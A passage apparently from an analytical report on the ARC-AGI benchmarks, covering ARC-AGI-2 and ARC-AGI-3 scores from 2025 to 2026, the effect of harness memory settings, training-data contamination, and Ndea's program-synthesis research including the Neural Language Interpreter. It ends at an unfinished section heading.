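ARC Prize expected companies to build general versions of these loops into their own systems. A few months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 30 points more than Poetiq's system for less than half the cost. Reasoning models already do some refinement in their chains of thought. *ARC Prize 2025* describes an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on the same task, so it can do much unnecessary work.

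Poetiq's system passes all four tests for program search set out earlier, because it runs real code, checks it and uses the results. Whether Deep Think passes depends on whether reasoning in text counts as running a program. The rapid change in their ranking suggests that, on puzzles like these, explicit program search let systems reach the following year's scores early, but at a high price.

### Very small recursive networks

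ARC Prize applies the term "refinement loop" to some neural networks too. The winner of its 2025 paper award, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), has seven million weights. The Llama model that Akyürek and colleagues used in 2024 had more than a thousand times as many. TRM works as follows:

1. It starts with the puzzle input, a first attempt at the answer, and a scratchpad of numbers that serves as working memory.
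2. It updates the scratchpad several times, each time using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
3. It uses the scratchpad to revise the answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

TRM passes its work through the same small network repeatedly, so it can do a long computation with few weights, whereas a large network gets its depth from many layers, each with its own weights. Having few weights also makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

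Unlike Poetiq's loop, TRM's has no step that runs a candidate rule on the example pairs to see whether it works. The network revises its answer because it was trained to turn poor answers into better ones. If this counts as program search, the program is a set of weights that nobody can read.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It trains a new network from random weights on each puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Training pushes the network towards the shortest description of the puzzle by penalising both errors in the known grids and the amount of information used to reproduce them. A network that has learned the rule can describe the grids briefly because it doesn't have to store them cell by cell, and it can use the same rule to fill in the missing output. This is a practical approximation of the algorithmic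 complexity in Chollet's 2019 formulas, using gradient descent instead of a search through programs.

CompressARC scored 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so the 4% means little. The 20% is more remarkable because it about equals Wind's winning score from 2020, though on an easier set of tasks, and the network had seen no puzzle except the one it was solving. Its designers did build some human knowledge into its structure.

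Others have since improved on these results. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It nearly matched TRM, scoring 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

These networks are the best evidence so far against Chollet's 2024 premise that gradient descent is a poor way to find a rule from a few examples. They were not trained on internet text, so retrieval from a vast memory cannot explain their results. But they score well below the human average on ARC-AGI-2 and can only solve grid puzzles. They give some reason to think that learning efficiency can improve without program search, but little indication of how soon a general system could benefit.

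### ARC data in the training of frontier models

ARC Prize believes, based on its tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think, that practice on ARC-like data has inflated the leading models' scores. ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits and never mentions ARC or colours, but Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and called 6 magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, so the model had evidently recognised the format and seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

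This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it does little to show that the exposure raised the model's score. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help solve a puzzle, and the colour code appears in many public files. ARC Prize acknowledges that it cannot tell how much the exposure helped.

Other results show that practice on similar puzzles does help. NVARC won the 2025 contest with a four-billion-parameter model that relied heavily on artificial puzzles. A frontier developer could produce far more puzzles than a contest team and train a much stronger model on them, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them did.

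Hidden test tasks stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't protect against this kind of practice because they closely resemble the public tasks. The designers matched the three test sets, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles will do well on all three. Similar scores on the public and private sets therefore show only that a model hasn't memorised particular tasks. By Chollet's formula, a score that depends on such practice represents less intelligence.

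A cleaner test would compare two versions of a model, one trained with ARC-like data and one without. Developers could run this test, though filtering the data and training a second large model would be expensive. Until someone does, the 95.8% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can learn something quite different.

In its 2025 review, ARC Prize accepted that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks at some distance from their existing knowledge. It concluded that developers can reliably automate a field when the model already has good knowledge of it and something can check the model's answers. It said human reasoning, by contrast, is not bound to knowledge. This overstates the difference, since people also reason better about familiar subjects. But if ARC Prize is right about the two conditions,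 AI will spread field by field as companies pay for the data and the means of checking answers, and building a general learner would still require a new idea.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams and offered a grand prize for reaching 85% on the private tasks. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, placed first with 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC and MindsAI relied on test-time training, and NVARC also used components based on TRM. The ARChitects used a language model that repeatedly revised its own answer. Adjusting a network or its answer therefore worked better under the contest's limits than writing explicit programs.

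After that contest, ARC Prize judged that engineering was the main obstacle to reaching 85%, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new science and new ideas. The 2026 contest tested this judgment by setting a target of 85% on a very small budget. ARC Prize also announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that this would be the benchmark's last official contest, so the top score would win the grand prize even if it fell short of 85%.

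*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. The four teams shared a bonus of $150,000. The winning score had almost quadrupled in one year and was within five points of the best commercial model's score on the semi-private set.

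Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works, so the win is not yet evidence for or against the claim that general intelligence needs program search. The winning solutions are open source, so anyone can read the code to find out how the system works.

Another leading entry, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, did search for programs. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. Several agents running the same open language model work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that transform the input grid. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system therefore has distinct candidates, exact execution, and an evaluator whose results affect its next steps. An ordinary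 language model guides the search, rather than the specially trained maps of program space that Chollet proposed in 2024.

Much of the work went into fitting that model onto the contest's hardware. Its 176 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but the four graphics processors hold only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder's system discards some of the network's specialised parts, called experts, and stores the others at three bits per weight. Further training then recovers some of the lost performance. One of the submissions also used weights improved by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many such choices combined rather than to any single component.

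This suggests that engineering closed much of the gap that ARC Prize had expected to require new science. Better open-weight models also helped. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% in August 2026, more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored in late 2025. Forecasters should therefore be wary when experts attribute a machine's failure to a missing idea, because a better model and a lot of careful engineering may fix the failure within a year.

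ARC Prize could reply that the contest measured the wrong kind of efficiency. Its budget covers the 12 hours in which a system solves the puzzles, but excludes the far larger amount of computation and data used to train the language model. If training is included, the 2026 entries may have been much less efficient than TRM, which scored 8%.

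## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games, March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver all the evidence for each grid puzzle at once, so its score doesn't measure how much experience a system needed to find a rule. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. Players gather their own evidence by making moves, and ARC Prize compares the number of moves with the number a person needs. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, although the count covers only what a player learns inside the game. The best verified score rose from 0.5% to 100% in eight months, but the same model can score 30 or more points lower if the software around it handles its memory differently.

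### The games

A game appears as a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and each game allows only some of these. Nothing changes until the player moves, so fast reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. Suppose pressing a key slides a blue square one cell to the left and shortens a yellow bar at the edge of the grid. *Exploration* means pressing keys to discover these effects. *Modelling* means turning the results into rules that predict what will happen next, such as a rule that the bar shows how many moves remain. *Goal-setting* means guessing what to aim for, perhaps a gap of the same shape as the square. *Planning* means finding a route to the gap before the bar runs out, and changing it if a wall turns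 out to move.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would require only core knowledge. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels require harder combinations of what the player has learned. To limit the role of luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would beat no more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted opening levels, one of which random play beats once in 355 tries.

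ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for the competition. The public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper about software for playing them. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize wanted this difference because it believed practice on similar tasks had inflated scores on the first two benchmarks.

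### Scoring a level by hand

The scoring rule divides the human baseline for a level by the agent's number of moves and squares the result:

Level score = (baseline moves / agent's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 24 moves and an agent takes 30, the ratio is 0.8 and the score is 0.8², or 64%. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. (The printed formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

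Later levels carry more weight. The table scores an imaginary five-level game in which the agent never finishes the last level.

| Level | Weight | Baseline moves | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0% | 0 |

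The last column adds up to 6.07, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 40.5% for the game. A further cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The overall score is the average across all games.

The launch scores of about 0.5% were very low on this scale. An agent would score 0.5% by finishing the first level at the human pace in four of 55 five-level games and completing no other levels.

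To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow agent could earn at most 4% for the level. But an agent stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, which are worth far more, so the effect is negligible only if the agent would have been slow on those levels too.

### The human baseline

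ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people played each game for the first time, without instructions, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the people who finished it. If five people finish in 12, 15, 20, 28 and 40 moves, the baseline is 20. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. People who gave up don't count, so on a game's late levels, which carry the most weight, the baseline may come from as few as two people.

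ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score is 100% because of how ARC Prize defined the baseline. A typical person scores much lower, because slower players lose points and many never finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for the harder semi-private games.

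Research on how people play has a similar bias towards good players. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses 144 recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the public games. It includes only completed games, and participants first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes.

### Scores from March to December

Commercial models at first did worse than some very simple programs. A small neural network won a 2025 preview contest by learning which actions were likely to change the picture, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. The best commercial model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

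The table lists the main results since then. All are for the semi-private games except the contest winner's, which is for the private ones. A harness is the software around a model during a test. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. The costs cover the full set of 55 games, and a dash means ARC Prize's announcements and the press reports give no figure.

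| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% | – |
| Mid-year | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | Over $10,000 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, max setting | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high setting | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
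| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | 49.8% | – |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | 97.5% | – |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% | – |
| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | Its own | 72.56% | – |

The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Tufa Labs come from Faisal. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had given Fable 5.2's score as 79%. The discrepancy may come from a different reasoning setting or a later run. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, although users still complained of faults in the model (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026).

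On the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. Opus 5 made the largest early jump, almost quadrupling the record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten. Anthropic didn't explain the gain, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* lists targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

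ARC Prize says it tries to discount training on similar games but, as with ARC-AGI-2, it has no access to the companies' training data. Such training should help less on ARC-AGI-3, because the hidden games differ more from the public ones.

GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $475 and $342 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Machines now needed fewer moves than people but still cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much.

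### What a model keeps between moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so before every move the harness sends it text containing the only information it will have about the game so far. A reasoning model produces a private chain of thought and a visible reply, and the harness determines how much of each it includes in the next request.

The Standard harness passes a model's visible replies back to it on later turns and discards its private reasoning. In the launch prompt, ARC Prize told each model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite notes explicitly. The Provider Adapter uses features that each developer designed for its own model. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapter preserves the reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier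 work.

OpenAI's engineers found out how much this matters when they looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The score had puzzled them, since the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it scandalous. In the replays, the model thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. OpenAI identified two causes:

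- **Discarded reasoning.** The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. It had to work out the game again on every turn.
- **Truncated history.** Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell this leaves room for only about 42 grids. A model playing a long level would lose sight of its first experiments.

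OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. With its reasoning available, the model spent less time on each move and followed a strategy for longer.

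ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as it did at the low reasoning setting. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that work moves into private reasoning, which the harness does not keep.

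In the bottom row, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, when the adapter presumably has no private reasoning to preserve. Retained reasoning therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Compaction probably accounts for much of the gain in that row, but ARC Prize didn't publish a test of each setting separately.

Better memory also reduced the tokens and time that runs needed. Across 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved on both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

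### Which score counts

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter. It points out that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points. It also rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two runs used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores still rose eightfold in about two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

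ARC Prize had good reason to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, because engineers can build their own understanding of the games into them. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case with a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a Duke University harness developed on three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on another game, but on yet another, the model scored 0% with or without it.

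Several teams have since reported near-perfect results on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past observations and use it to plan. Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models. But the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, an advantage that the human testers didn't have. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. These results show that the models can play the games with suitable tools, but the results are weak evidence of general learning because developers can study the public games before building their software.

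The Provider Adapter is a different kind of aid because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI had built them for ChatGPT and its coding agent. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses that engineers built for the benchmark and accepts general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledges that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

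The parity problem affects the rankings. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on the adapter. The comparison in The Decoder's headline has another flaw, because it sets GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. Even before the change of settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had done much better on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

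The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same information. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The adapter score is fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers remembered their earlier reasoning as they played. Nobody has tested how well people play if they forget their reasoning after every move and have only their notes. The adapter's one disadvantage for researchers is that nobody outside the company can see the preserved reasoning.

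### The 2026 competition

Contest entrants could build any harness, but their systems had to run offline. According to Frieder, the systems were limited to one graphics processor and nine hours. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the private games, and Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. No team claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won a $37,500 milestone prize in June for The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open language model that plays each game by writing and running Python.

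Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, used the same open model as his ARC-AGI-2 system. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available after the conversation grows too long to keep. The model's weights do not change during a game, so all the learning takes place in text and code.

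The contest score is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the Standard harness, because the two systems played different hidden games and the contest entries used software that engineers built for ARC-AGI-3. Still, the contest score shows how quickly cheap systems caught up, since the best verified commercial score in July was 30.2%.

### How Astra played

At the max setting with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If scores were not capped, an agent that used half as many moves as the baseline would score 400% on a level, so the benchmark can no longer measure much of the improvement.

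Before the launch, ARC Prize staff thought that an AI system might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. They now describe a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics plays about as efficiently as a human. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern for an agent called SARBLOH. In one run, the agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those it cleared. Its overall score was only 59.4%, largely because of the levels it failed to clear.

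That paper concludes that the score depends more on perceiving the grids than on planning. ARC Prize disagrees about perception because Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same grids once it had the right harness. Both could be partly right, because the Duke harness let the model examine its history with code, which may have helped it perceive what had changed.

ARC Prize found Astra's notes more compact and exact than similar notes by other models. In a game about levers that extend and retract, Astra wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. Another line matched each operation to the coordinates of the control that performs it. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number and the player's position, load and direction. ARC Prize describes the notation as an algebraic shorthand that Astra invented for each game,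 not a full programming language.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, the idea behind PRO-LONG is to keep the history in an external log and retrieve only the relevant parts. Astra wrote programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for plans. In a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added a program for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened.

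With code tools, Astra passes all four tests for program search set out earlier. It wrote candidate models of the game, ran them exactly, checked them against observations and revised them. It also built small libraries for individual games, which resembles how DreamCoder learns building blocks. However, ARC Prize doesn't report that Astra reused a library across games.

Astra's handwritten notation is harder to classify. No computer can run it, so the network has to predict what a plan will do. But the game then carries out the moves exactly, and the next grid shows whether the prediction was right. The game thus acts as an evaluator, which a chain of thought about a static puzzle lacks. The notes pass the test of execution only if imitating a program in text counts as executing it, as it did for o3.

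### Marcus and symbolic world models

Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can use to predict and plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates such models. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked, and he expected it to do best in fields where answers can be checked.

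The replays support part of his view. Astra represented the games as objects, quantities and rules, and its best work involved manipulating those symbols. The replays give no support to the idea that a network could do everything by intuition, without explicit descriptions.

But Marcus has usually argued for something more specific, such as the hybrids described in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI techniques help with planning and reasoning. In the adapter runs, ARC Prize gave Astra no planner and no way to run code, and Astra scored 99.9%. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the network both wrote the symbols and reasoned with them.

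Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an older reply to Marcus, anticipated this possibility. It suggests that people have no separate faculty for modelling the world either. On this view, human thought is a tangle of patterns that approximates a formal model when it works well, so a network could learn to do the same without a part built for it.

The question remains open. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company's model could be using its own tools behind the interface, where a tester can't see them, and the notes may reveal only part of what Astra was doing. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% with only the notes and the record of past moves to connect it to its earlier thinking. The extra 37 points on the adapter depended on information that the notes left out, which may or may not have been symbolic.

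OpenAI could settle the first doubt by disclosing whether Astra had access to any tools. Researchers could investigate the second by changing a rule in Astra's notes and watching its next moves, as suggested earlier for chains of thought. Present evidence favors the explanation that a scaled language model learned to build symbolic models for itself. If so, Marcus is right that such models are useful, but he is wrong if he meant that engineers have to supply the machinery. Astra's performance also weakens the strict form of claim B, because it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need and has no known component for program search.

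## Ndea and other ventures built on program synthesis

In January 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that aims to reach AGI through program search guided by deep learning, which they had proposed in 2024. Chollet had recently left Google after ten years, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The company's name combines the Greek words *ennoia* (intuitive understanding) and *dianoia* (logical reasoning). Twenty months after the announcement, GPT-6 Astra, which took a different approach, mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3.

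Ventures like Ndea matter to AGI forecasts because they are looking directly for the invention that is missing according to claim B. If one of them found it, AGI could arrive at a time that forecasters could not have predicted from trends in computing power.

### Ndea's bet and its odds

Y Combinator, a startup investor that accepted Ndea into its Winter 2026 batch, lists it as founded in 2024 with 15 people. In 2025, Chollet said the company had a "small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving. Ndea's website calls the chance of success "low, but not zero", and in March 2026 Chollet put it at around 10–15%.

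According to Ndea's website, every leading laboratory is starting to explore program synthesis, but most consider it a small component of AGI. Ndea considers it as important as deep learning, and compares its state in 2025 to that of deep learning in about 2012. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to switch to deep learning.

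Program synthesis had no victory in 2025 comparable to AlexNet's. The top entries in that year's ARC contest worked mainly by adjusting a network's weights or revising its answers, not by writing programs. Even if the comparison holds, it doesn't suggest a quick breakthrough, since GPT-3 came eight years after AlexNet and the same interval from 2025 would end in 2033.

Ndea's researchers have published some of their work, including Céline Hocquette's *Relational Decomposition for Program Synthesis*, which makes symbolic learning more efficient by changing how problems are represented, without adding domain-specific knowledge. The company also runs a podcast on program synthesis, whose guests have included DreamCoder's lead author, Kevin Ellis. In February 2026, Ndea advertised for a specialist in guiding searches to work on "the most advanced program synthesis system". Its posts from the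 first half of that year include no benchmark score for the system.

### Symbolic descent

In *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), an episode of Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast, Chollet called Ndea's method *symbolic descent* and presented it as an alternative to deep learning.

Symbolic descent would replace the neural network with a symbolic model, such as a program or a formula, and gradient descent with a search for the shortest such model that explains the data. Summify links this to the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest model of some data is the most likely to generalize.

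The principle counts the length of the program plus the length of any corrections it needs. Suppose a dataset contains 100 outputs of ten bits each, which take 1,000 bits to store directly. A 60-bit program gets 95 of them right. Each of the five exceptions takes seven bits to locate and ten to correct, so the full description is 60 + 5 × 17 = 145 bits. This is shorter than a 200-bit program that gets every output right, so the principle favours the 60-bit program and treats the exceptions as noise. With ten exceptions, the 60-bit program's full description would grow to 230 bits, and the principle would favour the 200-bit program.

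Ndea's website describes a stricter standard, a search for programs that "perfectly explain observed data". A perfect fit suits ARC puzzles, which contain no errors, but a system that required one for scientific measurements would also fit the noise.

Symbolic descent is also hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2019 formula, which gives no credit for finding the shortest program that fits the training data. This mismatch is a bigger problem for the formula than for symbolic descent, since finding short programs is clearly useful.

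The shortest programs are hard to find in practice. Gradient descent works by making small changes to weights, and programs can't be changed in small steps. Replacing *sort* with *reverse* in the earlier list puzzle changes the output completely, and there is no operation halfway between the two. No general method can confirm that a program is the shortest possible either, so in practice the system would have to use programs that are short but not necessarily the shortest.

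Symbolic descent therefore needs another way to guide its search. The Decoder's report on an earlier talk describes a plan in which deep learning narrows the search and the system draws on a growing library of abstractions. DreamCoder had both features in 2020. Chollet has explained what symbolic descent should achieve in more detail than how it works, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it would avoid DreamCoder's weaknesses.

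If it works, he expects it to need much less training data than deep learning and less compute to run, and to combine what it has learned more flexibly. He also thinks the core of an AGI might be a program of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large store of knowledge. In that case, more data centres would help mainly by speeding up the search for that program.

### A network that learns its own programming language

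*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), which keeps gradient descent and changes the programs so that gradient descent can work on them. Clément Bonnet works at Ndea, and his three co-authors work at universities. They thank Chollet for early conversations that inspired the design.

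Most program searches depend on a domain-specific language (DSL) written by hand. NLI starts with a vocabulary of 512 tokens, only one of which has a set meaning, "skip". It learns from examples what the others should do, using two neural networks. The *inductor* writes programs and the *interpreter* runs them.

1. The inductor reads the example pairs and assigns probabilities to the tokens at each position in the program.
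2. The interpreter applies the first token to the input, the second token to the result, and so on. The same network performs every step, so a program can be longer than any the system met in training.
3. During training, the system hides the output of one pair, predicts it using a program based on the other pairs, and adjusts both networks to reduce the error. It never sees the true program.
4. At test time, the inductor's program is a first guess. The system runs it on the example pairs, measures the error, and uses gradient descent to improve the program. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

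Gradient descent can improve a program in this system because each position can hold a mixture of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another. These proportions can change slightly, so the errors indicate which way to adjust them. The system gradually lowers a setting called the temperature, which pushes each mixture towards a single token. NLI failed even on familiar tasks when this process finished within the first 1,000 of 100,000 training steps, but solved them all when it took 10,000 steps or more.

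The main tests used lists of 20 numbers. In the first test, NLI trained on shifting lists left by one to five places and then had to shift them by six to ten. In the second, it trained on shifts of seven to nine places and then had to shift them by one to three. In the third, it trained on more than 20 separate operations, such as reversing a list or adding two to every number, and then had to combine two or more of them.

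Macfarlane and colleagues compared NLI with three other methods. In-context learning uses a network that reads the examples and then answers directly. Test-time training briefly retrains such a network on the examples. A Latent Program Network, an earlier design by Macfarlane and Bonnet, represents a whole program as one point in a continuous space and searches that space for a better point.

| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Combined operations |
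|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Test-time training | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Latent Program Network with gradient search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
| NLI, first guess only | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI with gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

Every method scored at least 95% on new examples of the tasks it had trained on, so the differences come from how well each handled tasks outside its training.

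NLI learned one token that shifts a list by one place and another that shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, which it had never seen, the search found a program that uses the first token four times and the second twice. Removing the discrete tokens cut average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 97% to 1%, and removing the step-by-step execution cut it to 2%.

These results support Chollet's view that programs made of discrete steps generalize further than fitted curves. But they count against his 2024 premise that gradient descent is a poor way to find such programs from a few examples, because it found them easily once the system had learned a suitable language.

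NLI was not efficient, however. It trained on two million examples of tasks to learn a few list operations. In the third test, it refined 8,192 starting points for 100 steps each, or about 820,000 steps per task. A conventional search that already had the 20 or so operations could try all of the few hundred possible two-step programs. NLI had to discover the operations, which is the harder part, but a person would need far fewer examples to do the same.

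On a harder benchmark based on DeepCoder, in which short programs sort, filter and transform lists, NLI performed about as well as ExeDec, which had trained on the true programs. NLI did better than the Latent Program Network on longer programs and new combinations of ideas, but worse when familiar kinds of operation came in a new order or an operation had to work in a new way.

NLI would need to change a lot before it could handle ARC. Its tokens cannot take values, so "add 2" and "add 3" need separate tokens. Its programs also have no if-then branches, which can express context-dependent rules like many of those in ARC-AGI-2. Macfarlane and colleagues say the computation required for search is the main obstacle to harder problems.

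### Tufa Labs and Poetiq

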